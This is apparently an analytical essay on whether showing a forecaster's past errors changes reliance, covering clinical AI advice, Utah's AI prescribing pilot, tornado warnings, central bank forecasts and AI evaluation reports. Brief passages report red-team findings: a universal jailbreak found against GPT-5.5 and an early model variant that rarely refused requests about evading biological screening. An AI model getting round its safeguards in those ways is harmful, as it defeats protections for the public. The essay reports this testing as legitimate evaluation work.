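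A trial of such a label would need a comparison group that doesn't see it, and would need to measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on clinical AI, found 13 studies that reported results separately for right and wrong AI advice, so doing this is feasible.

### Supervision of AI prescribing in Utah

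In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system's record helps determine how closely doctors must supervise it. Nolla Health uses the system to prescribe creams and other topical treatments to adults with mild to moderate acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes three stages of physician review. Doctors first approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy, then review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and finally check only a sample.

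News reports describe the stages by the number of cases. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the first stage covers 100 patients and the second roughly the next 500. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, says the second stage covers the first 500 prescriptions. From either report, a reader could conclude that supervision loosens automatically as the number of cases grows, whatever the AI's error rate.

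According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first. A pilot can apply to move to retrospective review only after the AI and the physicians have agreed in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. Hard stops are rules that should prevent the AI from prescribing, for example to someone who is pregnant or has severe acne. The office gives no error rate for the next step, from retrospective review to sampling. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla leaves the detailed safety protocol to an attached schedule.

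If the decision rests on 100 patients, the threshold is a weak test. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is compatible with a true agreement rate from 89% to 98%. No missed hard stops in 100 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3.6%, and the evidence is weaker if few of those patients should have triggered a hard stop. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, but those cases may not resemble live patients.

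Physicians who see the AI's recommendation before they decide may also approve some mistakes they would not have made themselves, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did. A high rate of agreement could then come partly from overreliance rather than from the AI's accuracy, and overreliance would lead to looser supervision when supervision is meant to catch it. Agreement would be a better measure of accuracy if reviewers chose a treatment before they saw the AI's choice.

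PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* describes stricter thresholds that Utah set for a pilot renewing psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals before the company can move to retrospective review, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000 before it can move to monthly checks. Both steps depend on a published error rate from a fairly large sample. The lower threshold for acne may reflect lower stakes, although the office considers starting a treatment a higher clinical responsibility than renewing one.

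Another renewal pilot, run by the company Doctronic, would have fallen short of both Nolla's and Legion's thresholds for advancing. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

In the acne pilot's last stage, physicians must review at least 10% of cases each month, along with every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. If the AI treated 100 patients in a month and made a mistake with one in fifty, a random sample of ten would have only about an 18% chance of including a mistake. A severe adverse event would bring back full physician review, but a run of merely unsuitable prescriptions could continue for months before physicians found it in the samples.

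## Evidence from warnings, markets and surveys outside the laboratory

People deciding whether to shelter from a tornado or what to pay for a government bond have more at stake than participants in an experiment, and many of them have followed the same forecaster for years. Economists and social scientists have studied whether these audiences respond to a forecaster's record. Their field studies compare places or periods in which the forecaster did well with ones in which it did badly, but these may differ in many other ways. None of the studies randomized who saw the record.

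Many people who receive tornado warnings may not know how often past warnings were false. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. The National Weather Service (NWS), which issues the warnings, tracks this rate, but Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) point out in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that it does not actively tell the public its annual false alarm ratio and has no way to notify people that a particular warning was false. Residents form their own impression from the weather and from what they hear about it. Research on tornado warnings is therefore closer to the experiments in which people experienced errors than to those in which they read about them.

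### False alarms and tornado deaths

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States with different false alarm ratios to estimate how tornado deaths and injuries varied with the ratio from 1986 to 2004. They controlled for other factors, such as the tornado's intensity and the length of advance warning. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. They estimated that the fall in the national ratio between 1986 and 2004 reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

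A weather service can usually detect more tornadoes if it accepts more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to improve detection, or by doing the reverse.

Deaths are better evidence than questionnaire answers, but nobody observed whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for other reasons. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, note that the frequency of forecast errors probably varies with where people live, and so do income, background risk and willingness to take risks. The Southeast, for instance, has many weak, short-lived tornadoes, which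 forecasters worry lead to false alarms, and many mobile homes, which offer little protection. Researchers can adjust for the number of mobile homes more easily than for whether their residents have somewhere safe to go.

Casualty figures also can't show whether people relied on the warnings too much or too little. If the false alarm ratio rises from 75% to 85%, the chance that a tornado follows a warning falls from 25% to 15%. Someone who has to leave a mobile home and drive to a shelter might then reasonably respond less often. The figures include people who died after ignoring a correct warning, but not the time and trouble that others saved by ignoring false ones. A full assessment of reliance would count both, though the deaths probably matter far more, since sheltering usually takes little time or effort.

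### What residents believe and what they do

In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) used a large regional survey to test whether people notice false alarms and lose trust, which could explain why false alarms might make them ignore warnings. People who thought the warnings were more accurate trusted the National Weather Service (NWS) more, and those who trusted it more were more likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. The researchers also matched the answers to NWS archives and found that people's views of accuracy depended partly on how accurate the warnings had been and partly on people's knowledge and demographic characteristics.

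People may respond to a real warning differently from how they say they would respond to an imaginary one. Trust and perceived accuracy can also influence each other. For example, someone who likes the local forecaster may forget the false alarms. Trainor and colleagues tried to get closer to real behaviour by telephoning people within about a month of a severe weather event and asking what they had done. They completed 804 interviews after 17 events between 2008 and 2010.

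People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The reported coefficients imply that, for a ratio ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. Having no family emergency plan lowered the odds of action by about as much as a 38-point increase in the false alarm ratio.

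Yet people in these counties did not seem to know that they had more false alarms. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2, although the true ratio was above 50% in most areas. Once Trainor and colleagues accounted for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict perceived frequency, and perceived frequency did not predict action. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation Ripberger and colleagues support, that errors affect behaviour by changing what people believe about accuracy.

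Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no effect of the actual false alarm ratio on behaviour. Their four online surveys in 2016 covered 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents to the first two surveys estimated the ratio in their area at 39% on average, while the true ratio in their counties averaged 87%. The odds and ranges in the table below come from the published coefficients and significance levels.

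| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between actual and perceived false alarms | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Change in the odds of acting when the actual ratio is ten points higher | −18% | +6% | +3% |
| 95% range for that change | −28% to −7% | −3% to +15% | −6% to +13% |

The ranges hardly overlap, so if they are right, chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. But the range for Trainor and colleagues is probably too narrow. Everyone interviewed after the same event had the same false alarm ratio, so for this question the 804 interviews amount to a comparison of 17 places, and a few unusual places could produce the result.

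The way Trainor and colleagues calculated the ratio may also have contributed, because they averaged it over three years, including the year of the event they asked about. Two of the 17 events were false alarms, which would have raised the ratio in those counties. If people there took no action because the sky looked harmless, action would be less common where the ratio was higher, even if nobody remembered an earlier false alarm.

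Lim and colleagues have the opposite problem, because their counties differed less. About 30% of their data came from counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. They also asked about a tornado that might have happened years earlier, so people may have misremembered what they did. The surveys took place after mobile phone alerts had become common, which could have changed how people respond to warnings.

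Neither study's sample is representative of the population. Only 11% of the households that Trainor and colleagues tried to reach gave an interview, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with an average of 13% in the counties studied. In both studies, a county's ratio is only a rough measure of what one resident experienced, because a warning may cover an area at the other end of the county.

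People disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% described a warning without good cause, such as a mistaken sighting or a lie. Another 7% described tests or malfunctions. Someone who counts only unjustified warnings could truthfully report few false alarms in a county where three-quarters of warnings do not come true.

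In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, people who thought false alarms were more common were, surprisingly, slightly more likely to say they had taken action. The odds rose by 0.8% for each percentage point increase in the false alarm rate they perceived. People who thought the warnings were more accurate were also more likely to say they had acted, and the two beliefs were almost unrelated. Lim and colleagues suggest that people regard false alarms and accuracy as separate topics. Alternatively, some respondents may choose high numbers on any scale and also tend to say that they took action. An earlier study by Jauernic and van den Broeke, which Lim and colleagues cite, found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

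The surveys do consistently show that residents overestimate the accuracy of warnings, whereas the German households in Bulutay's study underestimated the accuracy of the European Central Bank. If the NWS published its false alarm ratio for each county, many residents would learn that false alarms are about twice as common as they had thought. They might then shelter less, unless the NWS also explained why a warning with a 15% or 25% chance of being right is worth obeying. The evidence on actual ratios can't show whether they would, because residents who don't know the ratio can't react to the figure itself.

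### Missed events

Lim and colleagues report that in the survey by Ripberger and colleagues, both false alarms and tornadoes that struck without warning lowered trust and intentions to act. But a missed tornado also gives people a reason to be more careful, because it shows that they can't assume they are safe when no warning comes.

Field data can't easily separate these effects, so Hembach-Stunden and colleagues ran an online experiment with members of the British public. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants had 500 points and saw a forecast of the chance of an extreme climate, which would cause losses. The forecast came with a warning when the stated chance was at least 60%. Participants then said how much they would pay for protection. For the first nine seasons, the researchers randomly assigned them to forecasts that were accurate, prone to false alarms, or prone to missed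 alarms. In the tenth, everyone's forecasts were accurate.

By design, about 57% of warnings were false in the group with many false alarms, compared with 28% in the group with accurate forecasts. Participants in the first group paid less for protection after a later warning, but the false alarms did not change what they paid when there was no warning.

In the group with many missed alarms, an extreme season followed about 57% of the forecasts without a warning. As expected, these participants later paid more for protection when there was no warning. They also paid more when there was a warning, which surprised Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, because about four in five of the few warnings this group saw were false, which alone was a reason to pay less after a warning. Participants may have concluded that the forecasts generally understated the danger, and assumed a higher risk than each forecast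 implied.

A record of missed events could therefore make people think less of a forecaster and still protect themselves more. But both kinds of error had small effects compared with the probability stated in the forecast. Participants who had seen many errors still paid more when the stated chance of an extreme season was higher. Those who had seen many missed events, however, distinguished less between high and low probabilities, so they were more likely to overspend when the probability was low.

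### Bond yields after good and bad forecasts

Bond traders should know more about a forecaster's record than most people under a tornado warning, because they can make money by studying a central bank's mistakes. After their experiment, McMahon and Rholes analyzed how traders reacted to 72 of the Bank of England's quarterly Inflation Reports from 1997 to 2015. In those years the Bank published its forecasts about a week after its interest rate decision, which makes it easier to separate traders' reactions to the two.

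For each Report, McMahon and Rholes measured how far British government bond yields moved, in either direction, in a 24-hour window around publication. They combined the Bank's errors for forecasts up to eight quarters ahead into a single measure of performance. They then checked whether performance had been better than its full-period average in the last one, two or three quarters. The table shows how much further yields moved after such a run, in percentage points (assuming the usual unit for yields). Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

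| Maturity of the bond | After one good quarter | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.036 | 0.050* | 0.064* |
| Three years | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.056* |
| Five years | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.037* |

McMahon and Rholes see this as real-world support for the recency bias in their experiment. The support is limited, because they did not compare the influence of recent and older errors. A single good quarter made no detectable difference, so traders do not seem to have judged the Bank by its latest result alone.

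It is also uncertain whether traders gave the forecasts more weight after a good run. The analysis accounts for the news in each Report, using six measures of how the Bank's outlook for inflation and output had changed. But it treats the Bank's performance as a separate influence on yields, and does not test whether the same news had a larger effect when performance had been good. The results show that yields moved more on publication after a good run, whatever was in the Report. They don't show that traders moved towards the Bank's view, because the analysis ignores the direction of the movement.

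Good and bad forecasts also came in runs. The Bank's performance was above average in the quarter before 39 of the 72 Reports. If good quarters had occurred at random, about 11 Reports would have followed three good quarters in a row, but 29 did. The analysis therefore compares a few good periods with a few bad ones, and bond markets may have differed between them for reasons unrelated to the Bank's record.

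From 2009, for example, the Bank's interest rate was close to zero, so short-term yields had less room to move. If its forecasts were also worse than average in those years, yields would have moved less after bad forecasts even if no trader had checked the Bank's errors. This explanation would also fit the larger differences for one-year bonds, since their yields depend most on the current interest rate. McMahon and Rholes adjusted for unemployment, output, inflation and measures of market uncertainty, but these may not fully capture the effect of near-zero rates.

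### Professional forecasters who follow the central bank

Hubert (2015), *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?*, found that central banks' inflation forecasts influenced those of private forecasters in Sweden, the United Kingdom, Canada, Switzerland and Japan. This influence was not linked to how accurate each bank's past forecasts had been.

Hubert used an earlier version of the test in a 2011 working paper of the same title. Hubert tested whether the central bank's forecast for a given date helped to predict the average private forecast made for that date a quarter later, accounting for the previous private forecast and economic news in between. Hubert then compared how accurate the central bank and the private forecasters were.

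In that version, only the central banks of Sweden, the United Kingdom and Japan influenced private inflation forecasts, and only Sweden's was more accurate than the private forecasters. Hubert concluded that the Swedish bank's accuracy gave it additional influence. In the 2015 version, central banks in five countries had influence, but it was no longer linked to their forecasting performance. The answer therefore seems to depend on the method or the data.

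British and Japanese forecasters had reasons to follow a central bank that was no more accurate than they were. The bank might know something they didn't, or its forecast might contain clues about future interest rates, which it sets. The benchmark weight for an equally accurate forecast is also 0.50, so following a bank with an unexceptional record doesn't show that forecasters ignore its record.

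The two tests also define good performance differently. Hubert compared the central bank's performance with that of private forecasters, while McMahon and Rholes compared the Bank of England's performance with its own average. A bank can have a bad year by its own standards and still forecast more accurately than everyone else, and professional forecasters who compare themselves with it would then have no reason to follow it less.

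The audiences and periods also differ. One test measures how forecasters revised their views over a quarter, and the other measures how prices moved within a day. Hubert's working paper uses data only up to 2007 to leave out the financial crisis, when private forecasts were extremely poor. This keeps a few terrible quarters from distorting the results, but it also removes the large errors that would be most likely to change anyone's reliance. McMahon and Rholes included the crisis and the years after it, so their data contain more variation in performance but also more upheaval that could explain their results.

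### Household expectations in Britain and Sweden

*Consumers' Approach to the Credibility of the Inflation Forecasts* (Tura-Gawron, 2019) compared consumers' inflation expectations with forecasts published by the Bank of England from 1993 to 2016 and by Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, from 1999 to 2016. It treated a forecast as more credible the closer the bank's figure for a year ahead was to what consumers expected two months after publication. Tura-Gawron then compared this gap with the size of the bank's recent errors, how much the forecast had changed from earlier ones, and how far its figure for the final year was from the inflation target.

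The table shows each feature's correlation with the gap. Rows group forecasts by the central bank's interest rate assumption. Since 1998 the Bank of England has published two versions of the same forecast, so the first two rows overlap.

| Assumed interest rate | Number of forecasts | Recent errors | Change from earlier forecasts | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 111 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
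| As markets expect | 70 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| The Riksbank's own plan | 30 | 0.12 | −0.26 | 0.66 |

Recent errors had almost no relation to the gap, and Tura-Gawron concludes that past accuracy does not influence consumers' expectations. A modest relation is still possible, especially in the last row, where the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.46. The gap was larger throughout when forecasts were further from the target. Before 2009, it was also larger when forecasts had changed a lot, but once interest rates were near zero, it was smaller when they had. Tura-Gawron suggests that consumers had become aware of the economic turbulence and preferred forecasts that responded to it.

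However, the gap is a poor measure of reliance, because it can be small even when consumers ignore the forecast. Suppose they never read the forecasts and always expect inflation of 2.5%. The gap is 0.5 points when the central bank forecasts 2% and 1.5 points when it forecasts 1%, so the forecast further from a 2% target looks less credible, although neither had any influence. This can't explain everything, because the gap was more closely related to the forecast's distance from the target in its final year than in its first, where the problem should be greater.

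Economic turbulence similarly makes it hard to isolate the effect of past errors. An energy shock can make a central bank's recent forecasts look bad and, by raising petrol prices, also raise consumers' inflation expectations. The gap between those expectations and the bank's forecast would then widen after large errors, even among consumers who had never heard of the bank's record. If the bank raised its new forecast at the same time, the gap could instead narrow and hide any loss of reliance.

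The German households Bulutay studied knew little about the European Central Bank's errors. If British and Swedish consumers knew as little about their own central banks' errors, there is no reason to expect their views to follow the record, and the lack of a correlation is weak evidence of how they would respond if a central bank showed it to them.

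## Whether AI evaluation reports and confidence statements should show past errors

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes an evaluation report, often called a "system card", on what the model can do and what risks it poses. Outside testers also publish reports. Most readers can't repeat the tests, and some results come from versions that lack safeguards and that the public will never use. A record of how accurate earlier claims were could help readers decide how much to rely on new ones. But evaluation reports mix measured scores, judgements about risk and forecasts of later ability, and each of these can be wrong in a different way.

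### Scores, risk judgements and forecasts

A measured score is usually the share of a test's tasks that a model completed. It is wrong if repeating the test with the same model and set-up gives a result that differs by more than chance can explain. Publishers also correct scores themselves. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared a draft that OpenAI had sent to journalists with the published announcement of its model GPT-6 Astra. The model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of whether an AI can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments, had risen from 98.6% to 99.99%. OpenAI said that it always verifies scores before publication and that such adjustments are normal.

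That correction of 1.4 percentage points matters far less than the set-up. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured 99.9% when the model used a special harness, the software that connects a model to a task, and 63% when it used the standard one. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the special harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests, so it could reuse earlier work. Both scores are correct, but someone who expected 99.9% from the standard set-up would be wrong by about 37 points. A list of corrected scores is therefore of little use unless it also gives the set-up for each.

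A risk judgement is an evaluator's conclusion from scores and other evidence. The LessWrong user ptd (2026), in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, quotes two from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI judged that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it was the company's first released model to meet the "High" threshold for speeding up AI research. Such a judgement is wrong if the model belonged on the other side of the threshold, so the natural way to measure error is to count reversals, separating ratings that were too low (missed dangers) from those that were too high (false alarms).

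A forecast of future AI ability, such as the score the best model will reach by a certain date, can be too high or too low, like an inflation forecast. It can also be wrong about timing, if models reach the predicted score years earlier or later than expected.

### Earlier claims in recent reports

Evaluators often compare a new model with older ones. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two new OpenAI models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same simulated company network. AISI states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the models as the public uses them. Such a comparison shows how the models differ, but it does not check an earlier claim, because AISI could have been right or wrong about what GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities meant for safety regardless of what the newer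 models can do.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows readers a problem, the change that followed and the result of a retest, though over days rather than years. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to the model on October 26. An early variant, with the separate programs that screen for biological misuse switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test. Variants with the full public safeguards had refused throughout.

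Earlier in the year, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general method of getting around its safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that outside testers working for it had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). An honest error record would have to list OpenAI's judgement as unconfirmed by AISI, not as correct.

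Some publishers disclose changes to their methods. The research institute Ai2 uses other AI models to grade part of its science test. Its *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) reports that Ai2 replaced those graders with newer models from the same families after providers withdrew the old ones. Disclosing this matters because a new grader can change a score even when the tested model has not changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists a change log first in its contents. The log is a sensible place for corrections, but a log attached to one document is a poor way to follow a company's judgements from one model to the next.

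Corrections can also appear where few readers will see them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. The models chose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs, and their choices were compared with experienced researchers' preferences. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60% agreement, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Baig and colleagues concluded that models perform worse than human researchers. In the comments on the LessWrong version, a reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their disagreements before finalizing their answers, while the models had not. One of the test's creators replied that it would be fairer to claim only that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The summary above the comments still makes the broader claim.

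The closest thing to a published record comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform where AI systems ("bots") compete against professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's scores from earlier seasons beside the new one. A score below zero means the humans did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3* |
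| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7* |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03* |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The asterisks mark the seasons in which the humans' lead was statistically significant. Wilson also warns that the latest improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. This presentation is a good model for other evaluators because readers get the direction, history and uncertainty together. But it records how well bots forecast, and readers would also need Metaculus's past expectations to judge how well it predicts the bots' progress.

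### The direction of errors in AI forecasts

Most forecasts about AI have come from people outside the evaluation process. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

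The table gives five of the forecasts. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome. For forecasts with a deadline at the end of 2026, the error is the gap so far. FrontierMath tests difficult mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. *AI 2027* is a scenario of unusually fast AI progress.

| Forecaster | Quantity and deadline | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | −62 points |
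| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | −30 points |
| Most forecasters | Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | −1.7 points |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 | −$10bn |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38bn | about $65bn | −$27bn |

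A reader who knew only the size of these errors might make the wrong adjustment. Suppose that in 2025 someone expected models to score 20% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and then read Todd's forecast of 32%. If they gave the forecast a weight of 0.5, they would have revised their estimate to 26%. If they had also read that AI forecasts tend to miss by dozens of points, they might have cut the weight to 0.2 and settled on 22.4%, even further from the truth. If they had known that earlier forecasts had mostly been too low, they could have gone above 32%, which is impossible with any weight between zero and one.

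Plus and minus signs can be confusing, however. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. The median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem, found by its AI agents. Measured in dates, the forecast's error is about +28 years, yet it was too cautious, like the forecasts with negative errors in the table. The words "too slow" and "too fast" would be clearer in a published record.

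Adding the average past error to every new forecast would also be a mistake. Todd attributes many of the misses to one question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. The errors are therefore far from independent, like a central bank's misses after a single energy shock. Todd also reports having corrected for this by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards. Todd's later forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, in which case raising it to allow for the earlier bias would have made it less accurate.

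Scoring forecasts before their deadline also makes the misses look more one-sided than they are. In October 2026, scorers could already tell that a forecast for December was too low if AI had passed it, but they couldn't yet tell whether a forecast was too high. Early scoring can't explain errors as large as the one for FrontierMath, but it is a reason to score the whole set again after the deadline.

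A different selection of forecasts can lead readers to the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 predictions and judged that only one, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. The other four overestimated how quickly AI would advance, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Someone who read only this site would adjust new forecasts downwards, while a reader of Todd would adjust most of them upwards. Both records can be accurate, since loud predictions are likely to be bold ones, so readers need to know whose errors they are looking at. With only five settled cases, the true share of such predictions that come true could also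 be anywhere from 1% to 72%.

### Reasons to publish a record

The main argument for showing past errors is that readers can't work out the usual size of a source's errors from a single report, and they have little else to go on. Audiences may guess too pessimistically, as German households did about the European Central Bank, or too generously, as Americans did about tornado warnings, and readers of AI evaluations may be making either mistake. If a developer's risk judgements have held up well under outside checks, publishing that record would give sceptics a reason to rely on them more.

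Showing past errors could also improve the reports. An evaluator who knows that next year's report must list this year's claims has a reason to state them precisely, keep the same test set-up and investigate misses. The Bank of England similarly traced its largest inflation error to energy prices and other causes. We can only guess whether AI evaluators would respond in the same way, because nobody has compared evaluators who keep such records with those who don't.

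### Objections and replies

An AI model's track record may not carry over to its successor. A central bank's staff and methods change slowly, while AI developers replace their models every few months, and the new models are not always better at everything. In November 2026, Wang reran the TASTE test with newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two scored near chance and one below it, all lower than Fable 5's 60%.

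The decline is uncertain. Baig and colleagues used only 92 pairs and put the margin of error at about ten points for each model, so chance could produce the gap between 60% and 50%. Fable 5's score was also the highest of many, so luck probably contributed to it. Several other leading models had scored near chance in August. But GPT-6.2 Astra's result is striking, because Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it leads another test of research judgement.

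That test, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results. It gave 20 models eight research problems and compared them with the best human attempt at each. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the human experts' score using less than half as much computing for its experiments. Mowshowitz mentions doubts about the test, including possible leakage. Even so, the contrast suggests that a model's record on one kind of judgement may be a poor guide to its performance on another.

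Published findings about AI also go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They judged that 44% had expired, meaning that no more than a fifth of the original effect remained, and that another 34% had weakened. In one 2023 study, for example, 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, but recent models rarely invent them. A result that was true of an older model can badly mislead a reader, even though the original study was not wrong and so made no error in the sense used here. Many results are also old when they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications, in which the median model was already 474 days old.

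The reply to this objection depends on who made the claim. Risk judgements and forecasts come from an organisation, whose staff, methods and incentives largely carry over from one model to the next, so its record is relevant even if every model in it is obsolete. A confidence statement comes from the model, so its record should start again with each version. Developers can build a new record more easily than a weather service could, because they can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers before release. For everything else, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) usefully suggests asking which parts of a conclusion depend on how close the tested system is to the current one. Accuracy figures and rankings usually do, while findings about people and institutions may last longer.

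Test questions may differ from the questions users ask. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. One such kind is the conditional question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A record of past errors should therefore include the type of question it covers.

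*Records are too short.* If judgements are independent and each has the same chance p of later being reversed, the probability of no reversals in 20 judgements is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. An evaluator with no reversals in 20 judgements could therefore still have a reversal rate as high as about one in seven, at 95% confidence. (The two-sided range used for the Utah pilots would extend to 17%.) To bring the upper limit down to 5%, the evaluator would need 59 judgements without a reversal.

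Real records will be even less informative than this. OpenAI's latest system card covers three categories of dangerous ability and two closely related models, which gives six ratings at most. If the company's tests missed something in one model, they could easily have missed it in the other. A judgement also can't be reversed unless someone re-examines it, so a record should say how many judgements were checked. "No reversals in 20 judgements" is misleading if outsiders looked at only three.

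A short record is still better than none if readers see how short it is and combine it with what they already believe. Even a short record can be informative when it is bad. An evaluator who is wrong only one time in 20 would have five or more reversals in 20 less than 1% of the time, so a record that bad would suggest a higher error rate.

*Publishers can choose a flattering record.* The European Central Bank's average error in Bulutay's survey covered a period that ended just before the bank's worst misses. An AI developer could also choose a period that leaves out its worst errors, or choose the tests that favor it. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 were "somewhat selected" to make its models look as good as possible on cost, although readers could click through to the rest. The choice of measure can matter just as much. In Sherburn's data, leading models' advantage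 in the use of computing has doubled about every three months since December 2025, much faster than before, while their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of a speed-up. A forecast of steady progress would look far too slow by the first measure and about right by the second.

The obvious remedy is to set the rules before the outcomes are known. A report could name the measure, the deadline and the person who will check the claim. Later reports could list every claim since a fixed starting date, including those about tests the developer has dropped. An outside body could keep the list, but it would need rules for which forecasts to include, since AI Forecast Ledger shows how much the record depends on that choice. Even Wilson's list skips from the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026, a gap that readers would want explained.

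*Visible errors may encourage vague claims.* An evaluator who writes that a model "could raise new risks" will never have to record a miss, but one who gives a probability and a date can look foolish. Todd did after giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematical problem by the end of 2027. If a record only counts embarrassments, people will learn to avoid numbers.

A better scoring rule would weaken this incentive. One common rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Todd's 7% gets a penalty of 0.86 on that question, while 50% would have got 0.25. But someone whose 7% forecasts come true 7% of the time has an average penalty of only 0.065 on them. If the record treats a missing or unscorable answer as 50%, evaluators who know something will usually gain by stating it. The record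 could also show how many claims were too vague to score.

Evaluators might also protect themselves by rating every model as dangerous. If their record counted only missed dangers, it would then show no errors, just as a weather service that warned constantly would never miss a tornado. Ratings that prove too high should therefore count as errors too, although they are harder to detect.

*Some judgements never get a clear outcome.* This is the most serious difficulty for risk judgements. By OpenAI's definition, a model meets the "High" threshold for AI research if its effect is like giving each of the company's researchers a very capable engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Nobody can observe the same company in the same year without the model. A "Critical" cyber rating leads the developer to add safeguards. If no attack follows, the rating may have been too high or the safeguards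 may have worked.

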